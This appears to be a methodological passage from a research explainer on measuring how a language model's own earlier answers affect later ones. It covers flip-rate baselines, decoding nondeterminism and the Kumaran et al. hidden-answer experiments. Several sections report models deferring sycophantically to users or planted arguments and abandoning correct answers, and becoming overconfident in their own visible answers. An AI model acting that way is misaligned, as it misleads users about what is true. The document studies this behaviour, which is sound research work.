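The exact test gives fewer false positives than its nominal level allows. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. At a nominal level of 5 percent, the rate averaged 2 percent. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the exact test's p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5 percent in their scenarios. The choice makes no practical difference to a split of 42 to 9. For a medical study with a split of 16 to 6, the exact test gave a p-value of 0.053 and the mid-p test gave 0.035, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold.

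McNemar's test applied to this table detects only a net change in accuracy. If planted answers made 30 correct answers wrong and 30 wrong answers correct, p would be 1, no matter how stable the model was in the rerun. To test the 20-point excess, the researcher can compare the planted run with the second fresh run on the 140 questions that the model first got right. The model gets 42 of these wrong in the planted run and 14 wrong in the second fresh run. The exact p-value depends on how many questions it gets wrong in both runs, but it is at most about 0.0002.

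Many researchers use the bootstrap to compute confidence intervals. They draw 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the measure. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. This works for adoption rates and relative drops as well as accuracy.

Each resampling draw has to keep all the answers to a question together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because answers to different wordings of one question are not independent. If a model answers each of 200 questions ten times and nearly always repeats itself, the 2,000 answers contain little more information than 200 independent answers would. Treating all 2,000 as independent would make the standard error about three times too small.

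Pagadala and colleagues report a real result much like the invented one. They asked Nemotron 523 questions, each with a passage containing the correct answer, once with the model's own earlier wrong answer in the assistant's turn and once without it. Including the earlier answer changed 102 answers from correct to incorrect and 18 from incorrect to correct, a net loss of 16.1 percentage points. Resampling by question gave a 95 percent interval of 12.2 to 19.9 points. Because they collected only one answer per question in each condition, they could not separate variability in the model's answers to the same question from differences between questions.

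A study that tests many models, wordings and histories will find some differences by chance. If 20 independent comparisons involve no real effect and each has a 5 percent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The p-value from the invented table would still be significant under Holm's method if it were one of 10,000 comparisons.

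The correction for multiple comparisons has to include every comparison made, not just those the paper discusses. Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's method in *evalci* to all 36 pairs in a published ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not significant. Dutta and colleagues compared full and fresh histories in five models, and only the difference for Llama 3.2 3B remained significant after correction for 50 comparisons. The other four models may still have been affected, since several of the samples were small. Huang and Zhang call an effect "unresolved", not absent, when its confidence interval includes zero.

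## How many flips come from random sampling, and how do hard questions distort the count?

In the invented example, 10 percent of the correct answers became wrong in a plain rerun. This baseline depends on how many questions the model gets right only some of the time.

### The chance flip rate

Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly in a new conversation. A researcher asks every question once, keeps those the model got right, and asks them again, each in another new conversation. The chance of a correct answer followed by a wrong one is p(1 − p), so the expected flip rate among the questions kept is

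E[p(1 − p)] / E[p]

where E is the average over all the questions. Suppose that p is 1 for half of the questions and 0.6 for the other half. The numerator is the average of 0 and 0.24, which is 0.12, and the denominator is 0.8. So 15 percent of the correct answers flip with no history at all.

The chance of a wrong answer followed by a correct one is also p(1 − p). A rerun should therefore change about as many answers from wrong to correct as from correct to wrong, as in the invented example with 14 of each, and leave accuracy roughly unchanged.

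If a planted answer changes the probability of a correct answer from p to p′, subtracting the rerun baseline from the flip rate leaves

E[p(p − p′)] / E[p]

This excess is the average fall in the probability of a correct answer, weighted toward questions the model usually gets right, so it doesn't show what share of questions the planted answer affected. If p is 0.9 for every question, an excess of 30 points could mean that the probability fell to 0.6 on every question, or that it fell to zero on a third of them and didn't change on the rest.

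Stricter screening lowers the baseline. In the example with p at 1 and 0.6, requiring three correct answers in a row cuts the chance flip rate from 15 to 7 percent, and requiring seven, as Ni did, cuts it to about 1 percent. This works only if the answers are independent samples. Repeated greedy answers nearly always agree, so they screen out very little. Strict screening also discards the harder questions, so the result applies only to questions the model almost always gets right.

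### Selecting questions the model first got wrong

Studies of a model's own errors select in the opposite direction. Among questions the model first failed, the expected share it fails again in a new conversation is

E[(1 − p)²] / E[1 − p]

If a test has three equal groups of questions, with p at 1, 0.6 and 0.1, the model gets 43 percent of all answers wrong. Among the questions it failed the first time, it gets 75 percent wrong when asked again in a new conversation, because most of those questions come from the hardest group. A researcher who showed the model its own errors, found the same 75 percent error rate and compared it with the overall 43 percent would wrongly report a large effect of history.

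The other 25 percent can mislead too, because it looks like self-correction. The model has simply returned to the answer it usually gives.

Huang and Zhang measured this return directly. They collected 21 fresh answers to each of 240 short moral vignettes. Where a model's answers were split, they put one of its minority answers into the assistant's turn and asked for a final verdict. The nine models in this comparison switched to the majority answer about 33 percent of the time. They would have switched 79 percent of the time if the second answer had been independent of the first, so the visible answer prevented more than half of the chance flips. The effect was stronger on arithmetic problems for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which changed at most 1.1 percent of their answers where independent answers would have disagreed 27 to 41 percent of the time.

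When a simulated user disagreed with a minority answer, most models abandoned it far more often, almost regardless of what the user said. Huang and Zhang conclude that flip rates on such answers mostly measure a return to the model's own distribution rather than deference to the user.

Chance can also move accuracy in one direction if the model starts far from where random switching would take it. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, followed each answer with nine rounds of a prompt such as "Think again". Accuracy usually fell. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-4.1 nano instead rose from about 10 percent by roughly 2 points. They suggest that the model was switching at random between guesses. If b is the chance per turn that a correct answer becomes wrong, and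 c the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct, accuracy settles at

c / (b + c)

A model that guesses among five options settles at 20 percent accuracy, so if it starts at 10 percent, its accuracy rises even though it has learned nothing from the conversation.

As a control, He and colleagues repeated 500 mathematics questions nine times without the follow-up prompt, and accuracy moved by only 0.2 to 2.8 percent. This supports their claim that the prompts caused most of the decline on such questions, but individual answers may still have changed between runs, because chance flips in opposite directions cancel out in overall accuracy.

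### An equal pull on easy and hard questions

Even after a researcher subtracts chance flips, a question's difficulty affects how large the remaining effect looks. Suppose a question has two options, each a single token, and a planted answer lowers the log-odds of the correct one by exactly 1. If the model starts with a 60 percent chance of answering correctly, its log-odds fall from 0.41 to −0.59, which is a 36 percent chance. If it starts at 95 percent, its log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.94, which is still an 87 percent chance. The same shift in log-odds lowers the chance of a correct answer by 24 percentage points in the first case and by less than 8 in the second.

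Temperature widens the gap. Dividing the scores by the temperature also divides the log-odds by it, so a lower temperature moves every probability away from 50 percent:

| Temperature | Uncertain question | Easier question | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% to 36% | 95% to 87% | 16 points |
| 0.5 | 69% to 23% | 99.7% to 98% | 24 points |
| 0 | 100% to 0% | 100% to 100% | 50 points |

Greedy decoding turns the first change into a complete flip and hides the second. Two researchers who used the same model, questions and planted answers could therefore report drops of 16 and 50 points, depending on how they decoded. With other starting points, as in the earlier Sydney example, greedy decoding can hide the effect completely.

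Real models show the same pattern under pushback. Huang and Zhang found that a user's mildly confident disagreement had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's fresh answers were fairly evenly split than on questions where all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on its ten most evenly split questions and 26 points on average. The same pull in log-odds changes the probability of an uncertain answer more, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that models are more suggestible when they are unsure.

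Between 175 and 223 of the 240 questions had unanimous answers, so together they still contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that this disagreement influenced most.

The uncertain questions also differed from model to model, so a researcher can't label questions as hard once and reuse the labels for every model. Nor can a model's overall accuracy replace sampling its answers to each question, because accuracy is only weakly linked to susceptibility. Studies that test only a benchmark's hardest questions need the same caution, since small influences are more likely to change the answers to those questions.

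### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical reruns

Greedy decoding removes the random choice of token, but token scores can still vary slightly between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1.

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the calculation gives identical results if the whole batch is identical. But users don't control who else is using the server, so the same request can get slightly different token scores at different times. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the two highest scores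 are close, a difference in the last bit can change which token is chosen. The rest of the reply then continues from that different token.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct replies. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With *batch-invariant* code, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. Larger batches do not always cause more variation. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a reply from Qwen3-8B changed at token 58 when the batch held 8 copies of the prompt, but not when it held 32 or 128.

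Most such changes affect the wording and not the answer. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, ran a small Qwen model on 3,380 benchmark questions with greedy decoding and compared repeated runs:

| Share that changed | After a restart | After reordering the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 24.6% | 29.0% |
| Extracted answer | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Correct or wrong | 1.4% | 1.7% |

With batch-invariant code, all these figures fell to zero.

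A baseline of 1.7 percent is much larger as a share of wrong answers, because the model got 86 percent of the questions right. If half of the changes went each way, reordering turned about 1 percent of the correct answers wrong and 6 percent of the wrong answers correct. A study that reported a 6 percent correction rate for this model at temperature zero might have measured only the effects of rounding.

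The flip rate also depends on the task. In the reordered runs, Rane found that correctness changed on about 6 percent of competition mathematics problems but only 0.3 to 0.4 percent of general-knowledge questions. Long derivations have more points where a token can switch, and reply length predicted flips about as well as the gap between the top scores did.

Different hardware can cause larger differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was up to 9 percent with 16-bit BF16 numbers and almost zero with 32-bit numbers. Researchers should therefore run the fresh and history-conditioned requests on the same system. Some researchers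 also replay the unedited history to see how many answers change anyway.

### What more samples per question buy

One sample shows only whether the model was right that time. When p is 0.6, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of 15 points, and an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of 5. A researcher needs about 60 samples in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall from 60 to 36 percent on a single question, and about 220 for the fall from 95 to 87 percent.

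Few studies need that much precision on each question, because they average over hundreds. Even two samples per condition let a researcher subtract chance disagreement. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) did this for a system that answers questions by searching documents. It compared answers before and after a change in the document collection, then subtracted the disagreement between repeats with the same collection. On one set of questions, 10.25 points of disagreement remained, and 10 of those points came from 40 questions whose answers were stable across repeats but differed between collections. For 35 of the 40, none of the answers exactly matched the reference, so a correct-or-wrong score would have missed the change on those questions.

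The chance baseline itself needs repeated measurement. Rane restarted the same system three times and compared the runs in pairs. One pair differed in correctness on 25 questions and another on 62. When the pair with the fewest differences served as the baseline, the test flagged the third run as a real change, although nothing in the setup had changed. Rane recommends at least three runs.

### Errors that a fresh chat repeats

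*Persistent errors*, which remain when the user asks again, look like the clearest sign of consistency pressure. *Not One Belief* tested whether they occur even without the history.

The main experiment gave Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions. In the next turn, the user asked the model to answer again and not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. All 81 of its wrong answers stayed wrong. The researcher then tried several ways of getting a correct answer to those questions:

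- Asking again in the same conversation fixed 1 error at the next turn and 3 by the tenth.
- Asking the original question in a fresh chat fixed none.
- Offering the option to abstain fixed none. The model abstained on 94 percent of these questions, but also on 62 percent of those it had answered correctly twice.
- A turn amounting to "I don't know" fixed 5.
- Stating the correct answer fixed 75 to 95 percent, depending on the wording.

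The model also gave wrong answers in the fresh chat, so it didn't need to see its earlier answers to repeat the errors. It most likely lacked the relevant knowledge, and it improved when the user supplied it. But accepting the correct answer doesn't show that the model recognized it as correct, since the same model abandoned 77 of its 119 correct answers when the user simply stated a plausible wrong one.

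The fresh chat was a weaker test than it seems. The model decoded greedily, so the fresh chat repeated the first turn, where the researcher had found the errors, and was almost certain to produce the same errors apart from numerical noise. With greedy decoding, a question with a 45 percent chance of a correct answer would fail every time if a single wrong answer had the other 55 percent, just like a question the model knew nothing about. The experiment therefore shows that these errors didn't depend on the visible answer, but sampling several answers per question would better test whether the model lacked the knowledge. The experiment also can't show whether seeing the earlier answer would have stopped the model from correcting an error it was able to correct.

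Two preregistered replications used more questions and other models. The researcher decided in advance that a method which supplied no answer would count as working if it fixed at least 15 percent of a model's persistent errors. The table gives the share that each method fixed at the third turn:

| Model | Persistent errors | Ask again | Fresh chat | Option to abstain | "I don't know" turn | Correct answer stated |
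|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, main experiment | 81 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, larger set | 230 | 3% | 5% | 0% | 3% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 160 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 9% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 139 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 92% |

No method without an answer fixed as many as 15 percent of the errors. The closest was 9 of 61 for Llama in the first replication, but most of those apparent fixes came from a formatting fault. The model ran past its end-of-turn marker and began another assistant message. After the researcher cut the replies at that point, a fresh chat fixed 2 of the 54 errors that remained. The 5 percent fixed in the larger Qwen set may not be real repairs either, because the fresh chat repeated the first turn's question and numerical noise could account for some of the changes.

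Some of these samples were too small to exclude a true rate of 15 percent. A later run, which the researcher had not preregistered, collected 298 new persistent errors from Llama and 269 from Qwen2.5-32B. Asking again, starting a fresh chat and offering the option to abstain each fixed about 2 percent of the errors or less. The "I don't know" turn fixed about 12 percent in both models, with confidence intervals that reached slightly above 15 percent. The conclusion is therefore firm for fresh chats but less so for the "I don't know" turn. When a language model helped relabel Llama's answers in the second replication, that turn fixed exactly 15 percent, but under the new labels, 9 of the 24 answers it had apparently fixed were correct from the start.

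### Runs of the same behavior in a conversation

Difficulty can also look like an effect of history when each turn asks a different question. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hallucinating, refusing a request or being *sycophantic* (going along with a user's stated view of an answer) makes a model more likely to do the same at the next turn. The researchers built 100 conversations for each combination of three open models and six datasets, and used greedy decoding throughout. They placed similar questions next to each other to make the conversations coherent.

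They treated each conversation as a *Markov chain*, a process in which the chance of the next state depends on the current one. With hallucination, the two states are a wrong answer and a correct one. Their measure is the *trace*, which adds the chances of staying in each state:

trace = P(wrong | previous wrong) + P(correct | previous correct)

If the previous state makes no difference, the trace is 1. A trace of 1.13 means a wrong answer is 13 percentage points more likely after a wrong answer than after a correct one. The mean over all datasets was 1.31, which Simhi and colleagues interpret as evidence that history biases later replies.

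Neighboring questions of similar difficulty would also raise the trace, even if the model had no access to its earlier answers. If r and r′ are the chances of the behavior on two neighboring questions and m is its overall rate, then a model that ignores history has

trace = 1 + Cov(r, r′) / [m(1 − m)]

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when neighboring questions tend to have similar values. Suppose that half of the conversations cover topics on which the model is wrong 70 percent of the time, and the other half cover topics on which it is wrong 30 percent of the time. The trace is then 1.16, higher than either hallucination result in the study. For refusals, the contrast between topics would have to be starker. Refusal rates of 88 and 12 percent would give 1.58, about what the study found. That is possible, since sorting by similarity puts the most dangerous requests together.

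Simhi and colleagues ran two further tests that bear on this. They shuffled the questions, and they looked at how Llama 3.1 8B answered the same question after different previous states. Adding the two probabilities they report for the second test gives the last column:

| Behavior and dataset | Similar questions together | Shuffled questions | Same question, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
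| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a correct answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Shuffling the questions lowered the mean from 1.31 to 1.06 and nearly eliminated the hallucination effect. Simhi and colleagues conclude that history matters mainly when the conversation stays on one topic. But shuffling also separates questions of similar difficulty, which could also explain the drop. The values for refusal and sycophancy stayed above 1 after shuffling. They are better evidence of a history effect, because neighboring questions in a random order are not systematically similar.

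Holding the question fixed is the stronger test, and it shows little effect for hallucination and a clearer one for sycophancy and one of the refusal datasets. Differences in difficulty could still affect the totals, because the researchers kept questions that appeared at least once after each state, and some may have appeared mostly after one of them. They also observed the previous state instead of setting it, so something earlier in the conversation could have influenced both answers. They say their work doesn't demonstrate causality.

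GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 on the hallucination and sycophancy datasets. These figures also come from conversations that group similar questions, so the same objection applies. In the open models, the traces correlated at 0.78 with the angle between a model's average internal states with and without the behavior, but this doesn't resolve the objection. Shuffling lowered the traces but left the angles almost unchanged, so the angle seems to reflect how distinctly a model represents a behavior, regardless of what came before.

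The conversation appeared to change some of Llama's factual answers. Of the trivia questions that came up in several conversations, Llama answered 9 to 14 percent correctly in some conversations and wrongly in others. The range was 9 to 10 percent with shuffled questions, where the trace showed almost no tendency for one error to follow another. Part of this variation may be numerical noise, and the rest suggests that history can change an answer without making another mistake more likely.

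## What happens when only the visibility of the model's own answer changes?

Simhi and colleagues could only observe what a model had done at the previous turn. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested several models more directly by asking the same question twice and hiding the model's first answer in half of the trials. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed 32.5 percent of its answers when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible.

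Kumaran and colleagues call the difference a *choice-supportive bias*, a term from psychology for people's tendency to favor an option because they have chosen it. They use the term for two effects of letting a model see its own answer. The model changes the answer less often, which is consistency pressure, and it becomes more confident in the answer. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues also looked for this bias in 19 models, using memory and evaluation tasks adapted from human studies.

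### Two turns and an invented adviser

In the first turn, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was 50 percent above or below the true latitude, which made the questions hard enough that Gemma got about three-quarters of them right.

For the second turn, the researchers built a new input from the question, the model's reply and another user message. In the shown condition, the reply contained the model's actual answer. In the hidden condition, the reply read "My answer is xx", and the user message said that "xx" had replaced the original answer.

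The message then described a fictitious second language model, the adviser, and gave a figure between 50 and 100 percent for its accuracy on such questions. The adviser's answer agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank (also shown as "xx"). The message ended with a note that the model could change its original answer and a request for a final one.

Two displays, three kinds of advice and six accuracy levels make 36 conditions. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each, at a temperature of 1.

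The baseline condition hides the model's first answer and leaves the advice blank, so any change in the answer must come from random sampling or from the model's sensitivity to the different wording. A second condition shows the first answer but still leaves the advice blank. Comparing the two gives the effect of the visible answer without any influence from the adviser.

### Reading confidence without leaving a memory

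A person who rates their confidence in an answer will remember both the answer and the rating. With a language model, researchers can avoid this by reading confidence from the token probabilities. After the words "My answer is:", the model computes scores for "a" and "b". The researchers recorded these scores but did not add them to the conversation. In the hidden condition, the second input therefore contained neither the first answer nor the model's confidence in it.

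The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided the scores by 3.3, a value they had fitted on 40,000 other questions to bring confidence closer to accuracy. This turns a raw probability of 99 percent into a confidence of 80 percent but doesn't change which answers the model gives.

Asking the model to state its confidence would probably have worked less well than using token probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the two measures in four models that answered without extended reasoning. Token probabilities distinguished correct answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A rise in stated confidence might therefore reflect greater commitment to a visible answer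 rather than a higher estimate of the chance that it is correct.

### Fewer changes and more confidence

The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B. The last two columns show how far its final confidence in the first answer was above or below the ideal level.

| Advice | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer shown | Overconfidence, hidden | Overconfidence, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | about 12% | 0% | 0.001 | 0.210 |
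| Agrees | near 0% | 0% | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.300 | 0.086 |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% | | |

The 12 percent is an unpublished figure calculated from the others in its column. It matters because the comparison with blank advice is the cleanest one, and Gemma kept its first answer in all 12,000 of those trials when the answer was visible. About four-fifths of the gap between 32.5 and 13.1 percent comes from the trials with opposing advice.

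The ideal level is the confidence of an observer who starts with the model's first-turn confidence, p, and applies Bayes' rule to the advice. If the adviser disagrees and has a stated accuracy of r, confidence in the first answer should become

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

With p at 75 percent and r at 80 percent, this is 43 percent. Blank advice should leave p unchanged. Displaying the first answer should also leave it unchanged, because it adds no evidence about the city.

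The overconfidence score is the average final confidence minus the average ideal confidence. With blank advice, showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. If its first-turn confidence averaged about 75 percent, close to its accuracy, showing the answer raised its confidence to about 96 percent. Its accuracy stayed the same because none of the answers changed.

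The score of 0.001 for the hidden answer shows only that hiding the answer did not raise or lower Gemma's confidence overall. Kumaran and colleagues describe the model as almost perfectly calibrated in this condition, but increases and decreases cancel out in a signed average. Confidence could have shifted on many individual questions, and about one answer in eight did change.

### What counts as opposing advice when the answer is hidden

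When the advice opposed Gemma's answer, making that answer visible brought Gemma's confidence closer to the ideal, from 30 points too low to 9 points too high. Seeing its own answer partly offset Gemma's excessive response to the adviser.

When its answer was hidden, Gemma switched much more readily than an ideal observer would. With an adviser whose stated accuracy was 50 percent, no better than chance, it abandoned most answers in which its confidence was below 77 percent. At stated accuracies of 60 and 70 percent, this threshold rose to 92 and 96 percent. An ideal observer would switch only when its confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy, so its thresholds would be 50, 60 and 70 percent.

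Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to contradiction in particular. In the hidden condition, confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.10 times as far after supporting advice. But the hidden prompt doesn't mark the advice as opposing. It gives only the adviser's choice, a or b, and the researchers classify the advice by comparing that choice with an answer the model can't see.

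Giving too much weight to all advice would also produce unequal ratios, because a fairly confident model has little room to become more confident. If p is 75 percent, r is 80 percent and the model counts the advice twice, its confidence moves 1.8 times as far as it should after opposing advice and 1.3 times as far as it should after supporting advice. Some of the reported asymmetry may therefore come from this limited room. The 85.0 percent in the hidden condition is best read as how often the model followed advice against its own leaning, and the drop to 39.2 percent as the effect of showing its answer alongside that advice.

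### Copying, context and authorship

Gemma might have kept its visible answers by copying them without processing the question again. To test this, the researchers asked which of two two-digit numbers was even, which Gemma always answered correctly. They also added a condition that displayed the wrong number as Gemma's first answer. Gemma changed 74.5 percent of these planted answers but only 8.8 percent of its own correct answers when they were displayed. If it had just been copying, the two rates would have been about the same.

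The test rules out copying as the whole explanation, but Gemma may still copy sometimes. It kept about a quarter of the planted answers on a task it otherwise never failed. Copying at that fixed rate would not explain the main result, since it would lower the 12 percent baseline only to 9 percent, not to zero. But Gemma could copy more often when it is unsure, and a task with obvious answers can't test for that. The 74.5 percent figure also averages over all the advice, which sometimes named the correct number, so it doesn't measure only how easily the model rejects a planted answer.

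A second control tested whether the effect arises because models favor anything written in the conversation over knowledge stored in their weights. The researchers invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 city-latitude pairs into the prompt, so the evidence and the first answer were both in the text. Gemma got 76 percent of these questions right. It changed 33.2 percent of its first answers when they were hidden and 17.2 percent when they were visible. The paper is inconsistent about whether this gap is significantly smaller than the original one, but most of the effect remained.

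In the third control, the second user message attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared. Gemma changed 31.3 percent of the hidden answers and 33.2 percent of the visible ones, which was not a significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model sticks to an answer only if it is the model's own.

The new message changed the answer's stated author, but it also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which is a good reason to give its answer little weight. Gemma had no such warning about its own answers. Stating the same accuracy for both models would separate the effect of authorship from that of reliability. The result does show that an answer's presence in the history is not enough to produce the effect, because the effect disappeared when a sentence was added about where the answer came from.

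### Other models and question sets

Three more models changed their answers less often when those answers were visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, received a harder version of the latitude questions, which kept their accuracy at about 78 percent.

| Model | Average drop in changes | Changed under opposing advice, hidden and shown | Overconfidence with blank advice, hidden and shown |
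|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% and 39.2% | 0.001 and 0.210 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% and 39.2% | −0.079 and 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% and 83.8% | −0.154 and 0.136 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% and 36.2% | not measured |

With blank advice, making the model's own answer visible cut how often GPT-4o changed it from 35.2 to 0.7 percent. The effect seems small with opposing advice, which GPT-4o nearly always followed, so a study that included only opposing advice would have missed most of the effect in this model. The figures for o1-preview come from 150 questions per condition, and OpenAI did not provide the token scores needed to measure its confidence.

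The fifth model, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek, was close to guessing on the latitude questions, so the researchers instead asked it which of two five-digit numbers was divisible by 8. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2 percent) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7 percent). The researchers concluded that it could not follow the advice and analyzed it no further, so the study doesn't show whether this model has the bias.

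The researchers also gave Gemma 3 12B four-option trivia questions from SimpleQA and fitted a statistical model to its confidence and its changes of answer. In the statistical model, a visible answer added about 1.4 to the log-odds, enough to raise confidence from 50 to 80 percent. The same statistical model predicted Gemma's behavior on grade-school math problems fairly well. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to questions about latitudes, although all the evidence here comes from one small language model.

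### What else "xx" changes

The two displays differ in more than visibility. The first user message says that any answer other than "a" or "b" will be scored wrong, so a history containing "My answer is xx" seems to show the assistant breaking the rules. The wording of the second user message also differs between conditions. And when the original answer is hidden, the offer to change it has no clear meaning, because the model lacks the information to determine whether its final answer is a change.

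If seeing "xx" lowers a model's confidence, comparing the two conditions will overstate the effect of seeing the answer. Gemma 3 12B shows little sign of this, since its average confidence stayed the same in the hidden-answer baseline. GPT-4o's confidence fell by 15 points in that baseline and rose by 14 when its answer was visible, so about half of the difference between the two conditions comes from a loss of confidence when the answer was hidden.

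Any slight change to the prompt could have caused that loss, not just the odd placeholder "xx". A model tends to choose an option when its score for that option happens to be high, so a slightly different prompt will on average lower that score. The researchers could have measured how much "xx" contributed by repeating the question with other harmless changes of wording. They also did not rerun the first prompt unchanged, so their baseline combines sampling noise with the effects of wording.

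In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) used a similar hidden history as a control, telling models that their earlier response had been "lost in transmission" and asking them to choose again. Most of the models that became less certain when told that their hidden answer was wrong did not become less certain after this neutral message. This is some evidence against a possibility Ackerman raises, that such an unusual, redacted history confuses models. In another of Ackerman's experiments, a new context that gave no reason to change an answer still altered nearly 30 percent of the answers on some questions, so a baseline as high as GPT-4o's 35 percent is not unusual.

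Other placeholders can also cause problems. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), one of six models often copied the placeholder "Noted." as its final answer. An alternative is to keep the text unchanged but prevent the model from using part of it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) did this by blocking attention, the operation through which a model draws information from earlier tokens. On one set of questions whose correct answer stayed the same after a piece of evidence was withdrawn, blocking attention to the earlier answer raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the block applied only to the last token of the input, so information about the answer could still reach the model through other tokens. This method also requires access to the model's internal computations, which most commercial services don't provide.

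### When keeping the answer is right

The visible answers were correct about three-quarters of the time, so a model that kept them was usually keeping a correct answer. Kumaran and colleagues counted changes that corrected an error together with changes that introduced one.

With blank advice, the bias may have made no difference to accuracy. Suppose Gemma first got 1,500 of the 2,000 questions right and changed 240 answers when its first answers were hidden. If these changes were random, about 120 right answers would become wrong and about 120 wrong answers would become right, so accuracy would stay at 75 percent. Showing Gemma its first answers would prevent both kinds of change.

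When the advice opposed Gemma's initial answer, keeping that answer probably improved accuracy. Such advice was wrong whenever Gemma was right, regardless of the accuracy the prompt claimed for the adviser. If Gemma were equally likely to abandon correct and wrong answers, its accuracy would fall to about 33 percent with the answer hidden and 55 percent with it shown. The actual figures were probably somewhat higher, because Gemma changed its less confident answers more often, and those were more likely to be wrong.

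Gemma had no information showing that the advice was so poor, and an ideal observer who believed the stated accuracy would often have switched too. If the adviser had been reliable, the same reluctance to change answers would have preserved errors. The study therefore shows that models are less likely to change an answer when it is visible, but not that this makes them less accurate. The rise in confidence is easier to call a mistake, because seeing its own answer should not make a model that is right 75 percent of the time 96 percent confident.

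### Authorship labels in newer models

The figures above come from the 2025 preprint, and a journal version appeared in 2026. No one seems to have repeated the exact comparison on newer models, but two studies from 2026 test the role of authorship.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and tried all four options for each question. Across six open models, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's message, depending on how they measured confidence. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

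Because only one option can be correct, the model's confidence in the four should add up to 100 percent. The average total was between 135 and 243 percent when the answers were attributed to the user, and between 198 and 315 percent when they were attributed to the assistant. The experimenters supplied every answer, including three wrong ones per question, so the increase did not depend on the model having produced the answer. Some of the prompts also changed "the answer" to "your answer", which may account for part of the difference. Because the study has no hidden condition, it can't show whether the assistant label raises confidence or the user label lowers it.

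*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) varied only the label on an argument. After a model had answered an MMLU question correctly, it saw an argument for a wrong option, either unattributed or with a note saying that the model itself had produced it in an earlier session. The note made all seven models abandon more correct answers, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The rate rose from 23.4 to 30.4 percent for GPT-5.1, but by only 0.9 points for Gemma 4 26B.

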